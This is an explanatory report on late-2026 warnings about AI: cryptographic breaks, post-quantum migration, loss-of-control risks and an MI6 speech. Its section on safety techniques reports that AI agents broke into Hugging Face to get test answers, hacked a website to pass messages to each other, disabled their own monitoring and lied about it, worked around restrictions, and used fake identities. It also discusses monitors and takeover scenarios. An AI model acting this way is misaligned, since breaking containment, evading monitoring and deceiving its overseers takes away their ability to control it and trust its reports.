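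Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point near a given location is very hard without secret information about the grid. This problem differs from the ones behind RSA and elliptic curves, so a discovery that weakened either of those systems would probably not affect lattices. The NSA can therefore sensibly recommend post-quantum methods as protection against a mathematical advance unrelated to quantum computers.

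The security of lattice-based encryption is also unproven, so many systems use a hybrid that combines a new method with an old one, and an attacker has to break both. Browsers already use a hybrid of ML-KEM, which is based on lattices, and Curve25519. If someone breaks Curve25519, ML-KEM still protects the connection, but the hybrid no longer protects against a flaw in lattices.

### Collecting data now to decrypt later

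In what security specialists call "harvest now, decrypt later", an eavesdropper copies encrypted traffic and stores it until they can read it. In the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), three US agencies warned that hostile actors could do this to the country's most sensitive information, and that the effects would be worst for information that must stay secret for a long time. By December 2026 the NSA was writing that adversaries were "already collecting" such data.

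For signatures, the risk is that equipment will still trust an old key when someone breaks it, and makers build some of these keys permanently into hardware. An attacker who breaks a signature key in 2040 could get equipment that still trusts it to accept a false software update then, but could not go back and plant one in 2026.

Planners use a simple inequality, usually credited to the cryptographer Michele Mosca, to decide when to start migrating. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to migrate to a new method, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old method. Data are at risk if

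*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, the hospital needs 5 years to migrate to a new encryption method, and the old method will hold for 12. A record sent just before the migration ends must stay secret until year 15, but an eavesdropper who kept a copy can read it from year 12. Only records sent in the first 2 years will stay secret long enough, so the hospital would have to finish migrating in 2 years instead of 5.

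An AI discovery can reduce *z*, the time the old encryption method will hold. If *z* is only 8 years, a record that the hospital sends today and must keep confidential for 10 years is exposed for the last two. Migrating overnight would protect records the hospital sends afterward, but it can't protect a record someone has already copied.

Nobody knows the value of *z*, and whoever finds a break may keep it secret. The migration time, *y*, is easier to estimate. *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes the NSA as saying that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system. If *y* is 20 years, a break 15 years away would already be a reason to hurry, even for data that don't need lasting secrecy.

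### Anthropic's result on post-quantum methods

On 30 November, two days before the US statements, Anthropic released four papers on lattices containing results that it had found with unreleased Claude models. The papers included a result about the new methods, and many people confused their release with the US statements. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that rumours had been circulating since at least 25 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI companies were withholding cryptographic "bombshells".

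The main paper describes an algorithm for quantum computers that solves some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA "asymptotically faster" than earlier methods, meaning that it is faster once the keys are large enough. Anthropic wrote that it is still dramatically slower than existing attacks for keys of the size people use. As a made-up example, a method that takes *n*<sup>20</sup> steps becomes faster than one that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps once *n* exceeds 143, but at *n* = 100 it is about eight billion times slower.

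ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use "structured" lattices, whose repeating patterns keep keys small. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in these lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. It still considered the two standards among the strongest public-key methods available.

Anthropic had shown drafts to the US government and to outside cryptographers, more than 20 of whom formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The group concluded that the attack fell far short of compromising the NIST standards. It advised organisations to keep migrating, to choose the highest security level each application can support, and to build systems that let them replace one method quickly. It also asked NIST to standardise more methods built on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

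The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* summarised the views that members of the group gave to *Fortune*. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell said that the attack would need computing resources beyond anything realistic. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM expected that researchers might improve it, but saw a very large gap between the theory and a practical attack. Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, pointed out that organisations that stopped migrating would remain on methods such as RSA, which a much smaller quantum computer could break. His argument is strong whatever happens to the new algorithm, because a possible weakness in lattices does not justify keeping a method with a known weakness.

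Some mathematicians thought Anthropic had caused the trouble itself. Elliot Glazer, quoted by thezvi, wrote that the result had not needed to be kept secret and that weeks of secrecy had led to unnecessary panic. He was judging only the lattice result, and two days later it emerged that companies had made other discoveries.

### The two statements of 2 December

The NSA published a press release and technical guidance for the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) quotes the press release, in which the agency wrote that frontier AI developers had told the government of new findings that weaken some of today's encryption. The agency said these findings, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, were "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". It told its audience to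 "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography.

The *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* is calmer. In it, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), NSA and CISA confirmed the disclosures. Their current assessment, made in consultation with the companies, was that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". They still asked industry and government to upgrade "expeditiously" because AI was improving so quickly.

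| | NSA press release | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Owners, operators and vendors of national security systems | Industry and the general public |
| Source of the threat | AI discoveries alongside quantum computing | AI advances |
| Severity | "Significant" | Not both "immediate" and "widespread" |
| Timing of the threat | No date | No date, and only a current assessment |
| Requested action | Accelerate migration immediately | Upgrade expeditiously |

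The statements are consistent because the NSA's "immediately" refers to when owners should act, while the joint statement's "immediate" refers to when an attack might come. As the inequality shows, an owner who needs many years to migrate may have to start now even if the threat is distant. The statements also address different audiences. A foreign intelligence service might spend a fortune to read one general's messages, but nobody would spend that much to read an ordinary shopper's.

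In the joint statement, the agencies denied only a threat that was both immediate and widespread, which leaves open an immediate threat to a few targets or a widespread one later. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, suggested that an attack might be barely practical and so expensive that few organisations could carry it out. Mozilla's engineers similarly assumed that at least one widely used method "could now be within reach of well-resourced state actors", which they called an "immediate but narrow threat".

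Together, the statements set wide, rough limits on how serious the discoveries could be. The joint statement would be false if anyone with a rented server could break common encryption, and the NSA's "significant" would be an exaggeration if the discoveries were only of theoretical interest. The NSA also had older reasons to push for migration. President Trump had signed an order in June to speed it up, and on 1 October the NSA had announced new measures under that order, citing quantum computing. It would probably have told operators to hurry this winter anyway, though perhaps less forcefully.

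Late that evening, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a joint statement saying they "strongly support" the government's guidance, as La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reported. The companies did not identify the affected systems or set deadlines for their own products, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption* (2026).

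Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, went further in his own post. According to La Nación, he wrote that Cloudflare had been told about something that was "a big deal", but that he could not yet give all the details. His post is better evidence of a real discovery than the companies' joint statement, because he put his own reputation behind a specific claim that others will eventually be able to check. In Doha on 5 December, MI6's chief also mentioned threats to encryption, but gave no details that would help identify the discovery.

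### Which methods the discoveries may affect

The undisclosed discoveries are almost certainly separate from Anthropic's lattice result. British cyber officials told reporters as much, according to IBTimes UK. The NSA's guidance is further evidence, because it still requires national security systems to use ML-KEM and ML-DSA at their highest settings, as iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* noted. The agency would have little reason to hurry operators towards methods that had just become unsafe.

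Valsorda thinks that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He inferred this from the list of algorithms that the NSA's guidance tells operators to look for in particular. The list includes all elliptic curves except the larger P-384 and P-521, so it covers P-256, but it does not include RSA. For systems that cannot yet move to post-quantum signatures, the NSA accepts P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, and sometimes 2,048-bit RSA for old equipment. Valsorda also argues that the discovery must work on ordinary computers, because a better quantum algorithm would pose little threat without a machine to run it on.

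A more ordinary explanation is that the list restates existing rules. Matishak and Martin reported that none of the methods on it had been approved for national security systems, so an official could have produced much the same list by copying those rules, without knowing of any discovery. This explains the NSA's haste less well. Valsorda points out that the agency now allows the common hybrid of ML-KEM and Curve25519, although it previously recommended against hybrids. That change shows only that the agency wants operators to move quickly, not which method worries it.

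Public research gives Valsorda's reading some support. In late October researchers in Bochum, Germany, published an algorithm for ordinary computers that breaks elliptic curves in fewer steps than earlier general methods, once the numbers are long enough. For a curve with *b*-bit numbers, Root.cz gives the expected number of steps as

2<sup>*O*(*b* / (log *b*)<sup>1/4</sup>)</sup>,

where *O* stands for an unknown constant multiplier. The earlier methods take about 2<sup>*b*/2</sup>. With logarithms to base 2, the new exponent for P-256 is the constant times 256 ÷ 1.68, or about 152 times the constant. The algorithm therefore beats the old 2<sup>128</sup> only if the constant is below about 0.84. The researchers gave no concrete cost for P-256, and nobody has publicly recovered a private key this way. The same formula applies to P-384, where the divisor is 1.71, so it does not explain why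 256-bit curves in particular would fail, except that shorter keys always fail first. The result does show that the mathematics of elliptic curves is less settled than it was a year ago.

Prince gave broader advice than Valsorda. Asked which systems were at risk, he said to assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, according to Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí*. Prince knows more than Valsorda about the discovery, but his answer covers nearly all the public-key cryptography in use before the post-quantum standards. He may have meant that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected, or he may have kept his answer broad to avoid giving clues to people who were trying to guess.

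The browser makers acted as if 256-bit curves were the problem. On 3 December, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256. Mozilla said nobody had told it what the discoveries were, but it understood there had been a substantial advance against at least one widely used method. Firefox will now favour P-384 over the 256-bit curves on websites that do not support post-quantum encryption. Mozilla may have relied partly on the same NSA guidance as Valsorda, so its decision is not independent confirmation. Google, which signed the companies' statement, may know more.

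On this evidence, 256-bit elliptic curves are the most likely candidate, but a weakness in RSA remains possible. There is no public evidence that AI has cracked either. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that businesses should still move quickly to the new algorithms. Others reacted without waiting for evidence, and Bitcoin, which uses a 256-bit elliptic curve to authorise payments, fell to a two-year low (Constantin, 2026, *Prince*). By 4 December, an invented claim that ordinary computers could match quantum ones had spread so widely online that Mark Chen of OpenAI publicly denied it.

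### The deadlines for migration

The NSA issued its guidance 30 days before a deadline it had set earlier. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Purchases matter because equipment may stay in service for decades. The NSA warned that buyers who ignore the requirement may later have to replace the hardware, since some of the keys that check a device's software are difficult or impossible to update after purchase.

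The next date, 2030, comes from the June executive order, but reports differ on what the order requires by then. Otto reports that it moved the deadline for the whole federal migration from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin report that agencies still have until 2035 to finish, but must protect key exchange in their most important systems by 2030 and signatures in those systems by 2031. Their account is more detailed and probably more accurate. Key exchange should come first because eavesdroppers can collect data now to decrypt later, while forged signatures become a danger only once someone can break the keys.

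Some of the work is quick. The NSA told operators that they can often reduce their risk by changing web server settings, without a major redesign. Post-quantum encryption already protects 52 per cent of the secure connections that Firefox starts, and Mozilla attributes much of the rest to web servers that don't support it. Post-quantum signatures are further behind. No publicly trusted certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for a website's identity, issues post-quantum certificates yet, so the owner of an ordinary website cannot complete the move to post-quantum cryptography.

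Britain has set a slower timetable. The NCSC wants large organisations to have a migration plan by 2028 and to finish migrating by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. If an organisation uses an old method in 2035 to encrypt a record that must stay secret for 10 years, it relies on that method until 2045. After the American warning, Richard Horne of the NCSC urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but advised most others to take "a measured approach" and improve their general cyber resilience.

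## Warnings that AI could outrun human control

In the letter that Andy Burnham read from on 30 November 2026, the AI Security Institute warned that people might lose the ability to oversee and control AI. This differs from the warnings about cyberattacks and encryption, which concern what people might do with AI. The Institute's argument depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement.

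### The letter and Burnham's evidence to MPs

In a four-page document, AISI's directors wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" but believe AI's abilities could grow faster than people's capacity to supervise and restrain them, The Straits Times reported. They added that the consequences for harm could be significant.

According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, a summary of a Politico story, the directors wrote that laboratories are using their own AI systems to build the next generation of models. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, which might show signs only after it had begun. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German news summary, also reports their point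 that no known method can fully ensure that a model acts as its developers intend.

"Highly uncertain" describes how firmly the directors hold their view and does not imply that they think the outcome is unlikely. A doctor who has seen one blurred scan may be highly uncertain whether a patient has a tumour and still order more tests that day.

AISI can test a finished model itself, but it presumably relies on the companies to learn how much of their research is now done by AI. It also cannot always count on getting access to the models. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

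Burnham told the MPs that AI development might soon involve little or no human work. The Prime Minister's Office explained that this would be a tipping point because AI could then improve itself in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. In the written statement, the world was "approaching" that point, but in the committee room Burnham said "We're at the tipping point", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The evidence fits "approaching" better, since nobody has reported an AI system that develops its successor alone.

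News reports also differ over who said that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributes the words to AISI's letter, while ABC News attributes them to Burnham. The statement would be stronger evidence if it came from AISI, which tests models, than if it were a politician's summary of what AISI told him.

Burnham said that it was not "all doom" and proposed four guardrails and an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. ITPro reported that he also drew on AISI's cyber tests. These tests are good evidence that models are improving quickly, but they do not measure how well models do AI research.

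### The steps of the argument

AISI's reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI does a growing share of the work of developing AI.
2. This could speed up progress in AI.
3. Present safety techniques are limited, and nobody has shown that they will work on much more capable systems.
4. So AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

### How much AI research AI already does

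Anthropic published the most direct estimate in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overstate Claude's role. But a constant bias would inflate both figures, so it could not easily explain such a steep rise.

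In an amended filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic also told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, quotes the passage. Companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors, which makes the filing more credible than a blog post. But companies also tend to list every risk they can think of in these filings, and the word "may" commits Anthropic to little.

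The essay also contains a strong objection. Its writer distinguishes "weak recursion", in which a technology is an important input to better versions of itself, from "strong recursion", in which it plans and develops its successor on its own. Weak recursion is ordinary, as when Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and railways carried materials for new ones. As far as the writer knows, strong recursion has never happened. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and OpenAI but almost none of strong recursion, because human researchers and managers probably still decide what the AI should work on.

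This is a good answer to the claim that recursive self-improvement has begun, but a weaker one to AISI, whose directors wrote only that it could come. The boundary may also be hard to see from inside a company. Researchers might let AI write the code for an experiment, then choose the experiment, then choose the project, and each change would look small. Signs of the process could appear late partly for this reason.

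### Whether AI research is speeding up

Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research estimated in Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself* that the biggest advances in AI may come from fewer than a hundred top researchers. A company whose AI matched those people could run thousands or millions of copies of it. Each generation of AI could then help design the next, so the gains would compound. The article cites research, based on interviews with AI researchers, estimating that progress could become 2 to 20 times faster. Davidson thought capabilities might even increase a thousandfold in a year.

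The best measurement so far is at the bottom of that range. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic for its study. It found that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Critics question both the measurement of the acceleration and its cause. Hyperdimensional describes the objections of David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who were also speaking for themselves. One was that the public report lacked rigour, largely because Anthropic had blacked out much of the data. The other was that Anthropic's spending on computing power had grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR was confident that larger training runs did not explain the acceleration. But AI companies also use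 far more computing power than before to write code, design experiments and generate data. If that spending caused the doubling, progress would slow again once the spending stopped growing.

A simple model shows how much depends on the work that people still do. Suppose that AI takes over a fraction *f* of the research and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes

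1 / (1 − *f*)

times as fast. If AI takes over 26 per cent of the work, research goes 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it goes 10 times as fast, and at 99 per cent 100 times. The first figure is not an estimate for Anthropic, because leading a piece of work is different from finishing it instantly, and AI also helps with work that people lead. But the model shows that AI could do most of the research without an explosive speed-up, as long as some slow human tasks remain.

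Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to expect that they will. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. AI research includes both kinds of task. Anyone can check whether a new program trains a model faster, but deciding which idea deserves a year of work takes judgement. METR's result does not contradict their view, because METR measured only well-specified tasks.

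Kapoor and his colleagues mainly argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects. This is persuasive for hospitals, courts and factories, where people have to change how they work before a new tool makes much difference. But it is only a partial answer to AISI, because a company working in its own data centres could develop a system that it cannot control while most of the economy is still learning to use the previous model. Kapoor and his colleagues also take the automation of AI research seriously, though they do not assume that it leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

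The second premise is therefore the least certain. The think tank IFP, in its own review, similarly found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but wrote that the resulting acceleration and its risks are less well understood.

Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until this year and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects AI to improve much faster within the next year or two. Christiano (2026) argued in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that AI is starting to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics. His forecast will have been wrong if progress in 2028 is no faster than it was in 2026.

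### What the disclosed incidents show about safety techniques

Developers have three main ways to control an AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. They train it to behave as they want, confine it to a "sandbox" (a closed environment where it can do no damage), and monitor what it does. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got past all three.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In the best-known case, a group of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They were looking for the answers to the test, thezvi recounted in *AI #178*. Other OpenAI agents hacked a German website in May and used it to leave messages for one another. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns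 mount* (Irwin, 2026) cited a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks before it became public.

In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to the ABC News report *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

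The same month, Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

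According to thezvi, OpenAI wanted to present the Hugging Face break-in largely as an infrastructure problem that stronger sandboxes and better supervision would fix. He calls it severe misalignment, meaning that the models pursue aims their developers did not intend. In his view, companies reward models for completing tasks, and the models learn to complete them even by methods the user has tried to block.

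The disagreement matters for AISI's argument because engineers can probably strengthen a sandbox within months, but if training produces the behaviour, more capable models will also be better at getting out. The evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. The agents took advantage of weak containment, but that does not explain why they tried to get out. Anthropic's models also worked around restrictions, so one company's careless set-up cannot be the whole explanation.

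Christiano thinks the usual remedies are unreliable. Penalising cheating during training sometimes produces a model that cheats more cleverly, so fewer detected cases could mean either better behaviour or better concealment. Monitoring may also be getting harder. Irwin reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than OpenAI's previous models, and that an AISI report had described an Anthropic model taking on "multiple fake identities".

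None of this amounts to a full loss of control. People failed to direct the agents, but no company in these accounts tried to shut its agents down and failed. TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) noted in September that there had been no major instance of AI intentionally harming people. Christiano argues that the Hugging Face break-in followed nearly the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. But he also says the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over. Those are large differences from a takeover attempt, since the agents were only trying to score well on a test.

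In a letter on the UK Parliament website, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient after the Hugging Face break-in.

AISI itself had been more reassuring a year earlier. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised AISI's December 2025 report on two years of tests. AISI's testers took only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models, but several hours, roughly 40 times as long, in a later generation. They still bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI saw early signs of abilities linked to autonomy only in tightly controlled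 experiments, and no model showed spontaneous harmful behaviour.

The jailbreak result shows progress in making models resist users who want to misuse them, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no such user. The finding about spontaneous behaviour is more relevant, though the incidents of 2026 have made it out of date.

The letter's standard of "fully" ensuring that models behave is very high, and no aircraft or medicine would meet it either. The directors also claim that nobody has reliable evidence that current techniques will be adequate for much stronger systems. This claim is more modest and harder to dispute, and it leaves open whether the techniques would work.

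### Whether oversight could keep up

The conclusion also assumes that oversight will not speed up as much as AI's capabilities. Suppose a company's safety staff need six months to examine a new model. If the company builds one model a year, they finish before the next one arrives. If AI research speeds up and a new model arrives every three months, the company will have built two more by the time the staff finish with the first. The first model may have done much of the work on its successors before its examination was complete, and if it cheats on tasks, it may have cheated on that work too.

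AI can also help the safety staff. Hyperdimensional points out that every frontier company plans to use AI to monitor agents, improve its security and study how models work inside, and suggests that safety research might be impossible without AI. If AI cut the examination from six months to six weeks, the staff in the example would keep up. But they would have to trust the AI that did the checking, and Kapoor and his colleagues think AI does less well at open-ended work, which includes answering many questions about a model's intentions.

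The strongest objection is that companies can wait, since AI does not become more capable until someone decides to train the next model and pays for the computing power. On the day Burnham spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The AISI directors allowed for this by writing about what could happen "on the current course". But a company that waits alone may fall behind its competitors. It also has to notice that something is wrong before it can decide to stop, and the directors doubted that the signs would come early enough.

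### How officials came to speak of losing control

A British government paper for the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park stated that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI. Experts in the Government Office for Science considered this "highly unlikely", according to City AM's *No10*. Such a threat would require AI that could outpace efforts to contain it and avoid being switched off.

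In early 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to Parliament about AISI's work. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, he cited an international report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and raised the possibility of risks coming "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He placed a copy of the letter in the libraries of both Houses, where few members of the public would have seen it.

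In his annual speech on threats to Britain in October 2025, the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, said the agency had to examine possible future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (McCallum, 2025, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*). He also described how terrorists and hostile states were using AI. Would-be terrorists had tried to use it for propaganda, weapons research and choosing targets.

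McCallum gave no evidence or cases, and he was open about how speculative his warning was. He promised to choose his words carefully because of the danger of hype, called himself a technology optimist on the whole, and said, "I am not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios." Insurance Journal (2025) included background on the *Terminator* films in its coverage. He told his audience to expect MI5, GCHQ and AISI to be thinking about the problem, but did not ask companies or the public to do anything.

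The subject became urgent in September 2026, with much of the pressure coming from inside the AI companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI act as intended, put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Days later the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development, TimesLIVE reported. In an essay that weekend, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that without sufficient safeguards, recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI.

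Eleven weeks later, AISI's letter gave nearly the same diagnosis as Amodei. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of what outsiders know about automated AI research comes from the AI companies. The diagnosis may still be right, and AISI has tested many models itself.

In September, several heads of state issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) responded on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, by calling for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. President Trump, by contrast, posted that month that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News noted that AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

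Burnham was still cautious in September. When the leader of the Liberal Democrats questioned him in the Commons, he acknowledged that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep the country safe. By 30 November he was talking about a tipping point.

Two days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, went further than either Burnham or McCallum. A Times Radio interviewer asked whether he agreed with an expert who had said that the possibility of human extinction kept her awake at night. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he replied, according to LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*. His remark shows that a minister responsible for AI takes extinction seriously, but he gave no probability and no new evidence. He then raised a more familiar worry, that Britain had failed to build its own technology in the past and now depended on foreign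 companies.

### Possibilities and forecasts

McCallum, AISI and Burnham all warned of a possible harm that they think deserves attention. Hubinger and Christiano made forecasts, which also state how likely a harm is and by when. Christiano said the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, though he hopes they will be more careful.

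To show that AI could escape control, one need only describe a plausible way for it to happen and show that nothing reliably prevents it. The disclosed incidents and AISI's point about untested safety techniques provide much of what is needed. A forecast of 10 or 50 per cent also requires a basis for choosing the number. There are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate, so Hubinger's and Christiano's figures express the judgement of well-informed people.

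Forecasts of extinction are also almost impossible to check. Human survival to 2036 would not prove Hubinger wrong, because a chance of extinction of just over 10 per cent means a chance of survival of nearly 90 per cent. Forecasts of nearer events are easier to test. Some AI executives expect recursive self-improvement in three to five years, a claim that can be judged by about 2031.

Describing risks in words can also obscure how close two estimates are. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "highly unlikely" means roughly 10 to 20 per cent. If the government scientists were using that scale in 2023, their reassuring phrase would be compatible with Hubinger's alarming number. They may well have meant something much smaller, and this ambiguity is a good reason for officials to give a number when they have one.

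## Warnings that AI could help build weapons and spread distrust

Five days after Andy Burnham told MPs about a tipping point, MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli gave a speech that covered weapons and deception as well as cyberattacks, encryption and loss of control. It was only the second time she had spoken in public since taking the job, according to The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026).

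### The speech at the Doha Forum

Metreweli (2026), in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, described conflict, technology and the erosion of trust as connected forces and said that technology "makes deception cheap". She also warned that hostile acts short of war are easy to misread because governments have no settled rules for responding to them.

She said AI was already serving "to accelerate conflict, and drive mistrust", CBS News reported. In cyber security, she said, defenders had raced in recent weeks to patch flaws that AI had found. She told the audience to expect more "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to change how a population thinks, as Russia spent more on misinformation and AI scaled up "personalised manipulation". Kahawatungu's *MI6 chief accuses Russia of sabotage, assassinations and cyber attacks* presents this as a claim that Russia itself was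 using AI for cognitive warfare. That is the natural reading, though she does not quite say so in the words that The Straits Times quoted.

She was more careful about weapons, saying that MI6 was "tracking emerging, potentially catastrophic risks" in which AI "might" speed up the development of, or access to, chemical, biological or autonomous weapons. Wickham's *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger* quotes the full sentence, which also covers attacks on infrastructure and cryptography. Tracking a risk does not imply that anyone has built such a weapon with AI's help. CBS News wrote that "rogue actors" might do so, but in the quoted sentence she did not specify who, so the warning could apply to a hostile government as well as a terrorist cell.

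Metreweli went further than AISI's directors on loss of control. She called recursive self-improvement "imminent", while they had written a week earlier only that it could come. She also said MI6 was "with the labs", so she may have been passing on what AI companies expect.

She then asked developers to let independent testers examine their models before release, give more support to cyber defenders, and "keep a human at the decision point" so that a person answers for any high-stakes choice. The request for testing includes open-weight models, according to IBTimes UK.

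In *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, Constantin (2026) reported her argument for early testing, which was that "released models cannot be recalled". This is true of open-weight models, because anyone may have kept a copy. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, but cannot undo what people have already done with it. Testing before release therefore matters most for open-weight models.

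Metreweli also said that AISI receives 0.004 per cent of global AI spending. If AISI's budget is about $80 million, that implies worldwide spending of roughly $2 trillion a year. Such totals normally include chips and data centres, so the percentage is a poor guide to how much testing would be enough, though it does show how small AISI is compared with the industry.

She wanted China to agree to crisis hotlines, incident reporting, testing, and the principle that humans stay in control. Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news report, explains the case for a hotline. If an AI incident knocked out services in several countries, one government might mistake a technical fault for an attack by another. A quick call could prevent retaliation while both sides looked for the cause.

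She announced no agreement or timetable, according to Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026). China and Britain both backed the 2023 Bletchley Park summit declaration, which called for cooperation but set up no hotline. The United States may be further ahead. China's foreign ministry said that China and the United States agreed in September on an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents, Hà Nội Mới reported, but neither country has announced that the channel is working. A hotline also depends on governments knowing what has happened, and OpenAI's reported delay in disclosing the German website hack is a good reason to pair hotlines with incident reporting.

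CIA director John Ratcliffe responded the same day by stressing AI's benefits, according to WGAU's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026).

### What changed between the two MI6 speeches

Metreweli had already discussed AI, disinformation and weapons in a December 2025 speech, but mostly in general terms. The table compares that speech with the one in Doha.

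| Subject | 15 December 2025 | 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace and scale of threats | Technology "will accelerate" them | Technology "is also accelerating" them |
| Weapons | Discoveries that cure disease can also create weapons | MI6 is tracking possible AI help with chemical, biological and autonomous weapons |
| Control | Power over technology is passing from states to companies and individuals | AI could outgrow people's ability to oversee it |
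| China | A rising power that MI6 must help ministers understand | Still a security challenge, but a necessary partner on AI safety |
| Requests | The public should check sources and consider evidence | Developers should allow testing, and states, businesses and individuals should follow cyber guidance |

The largest change is that in 2026 she made specific demands of the companies that build AI. In 2025 she had asked nothing of them and had spoken of AI as a field in which MI6 would excel.

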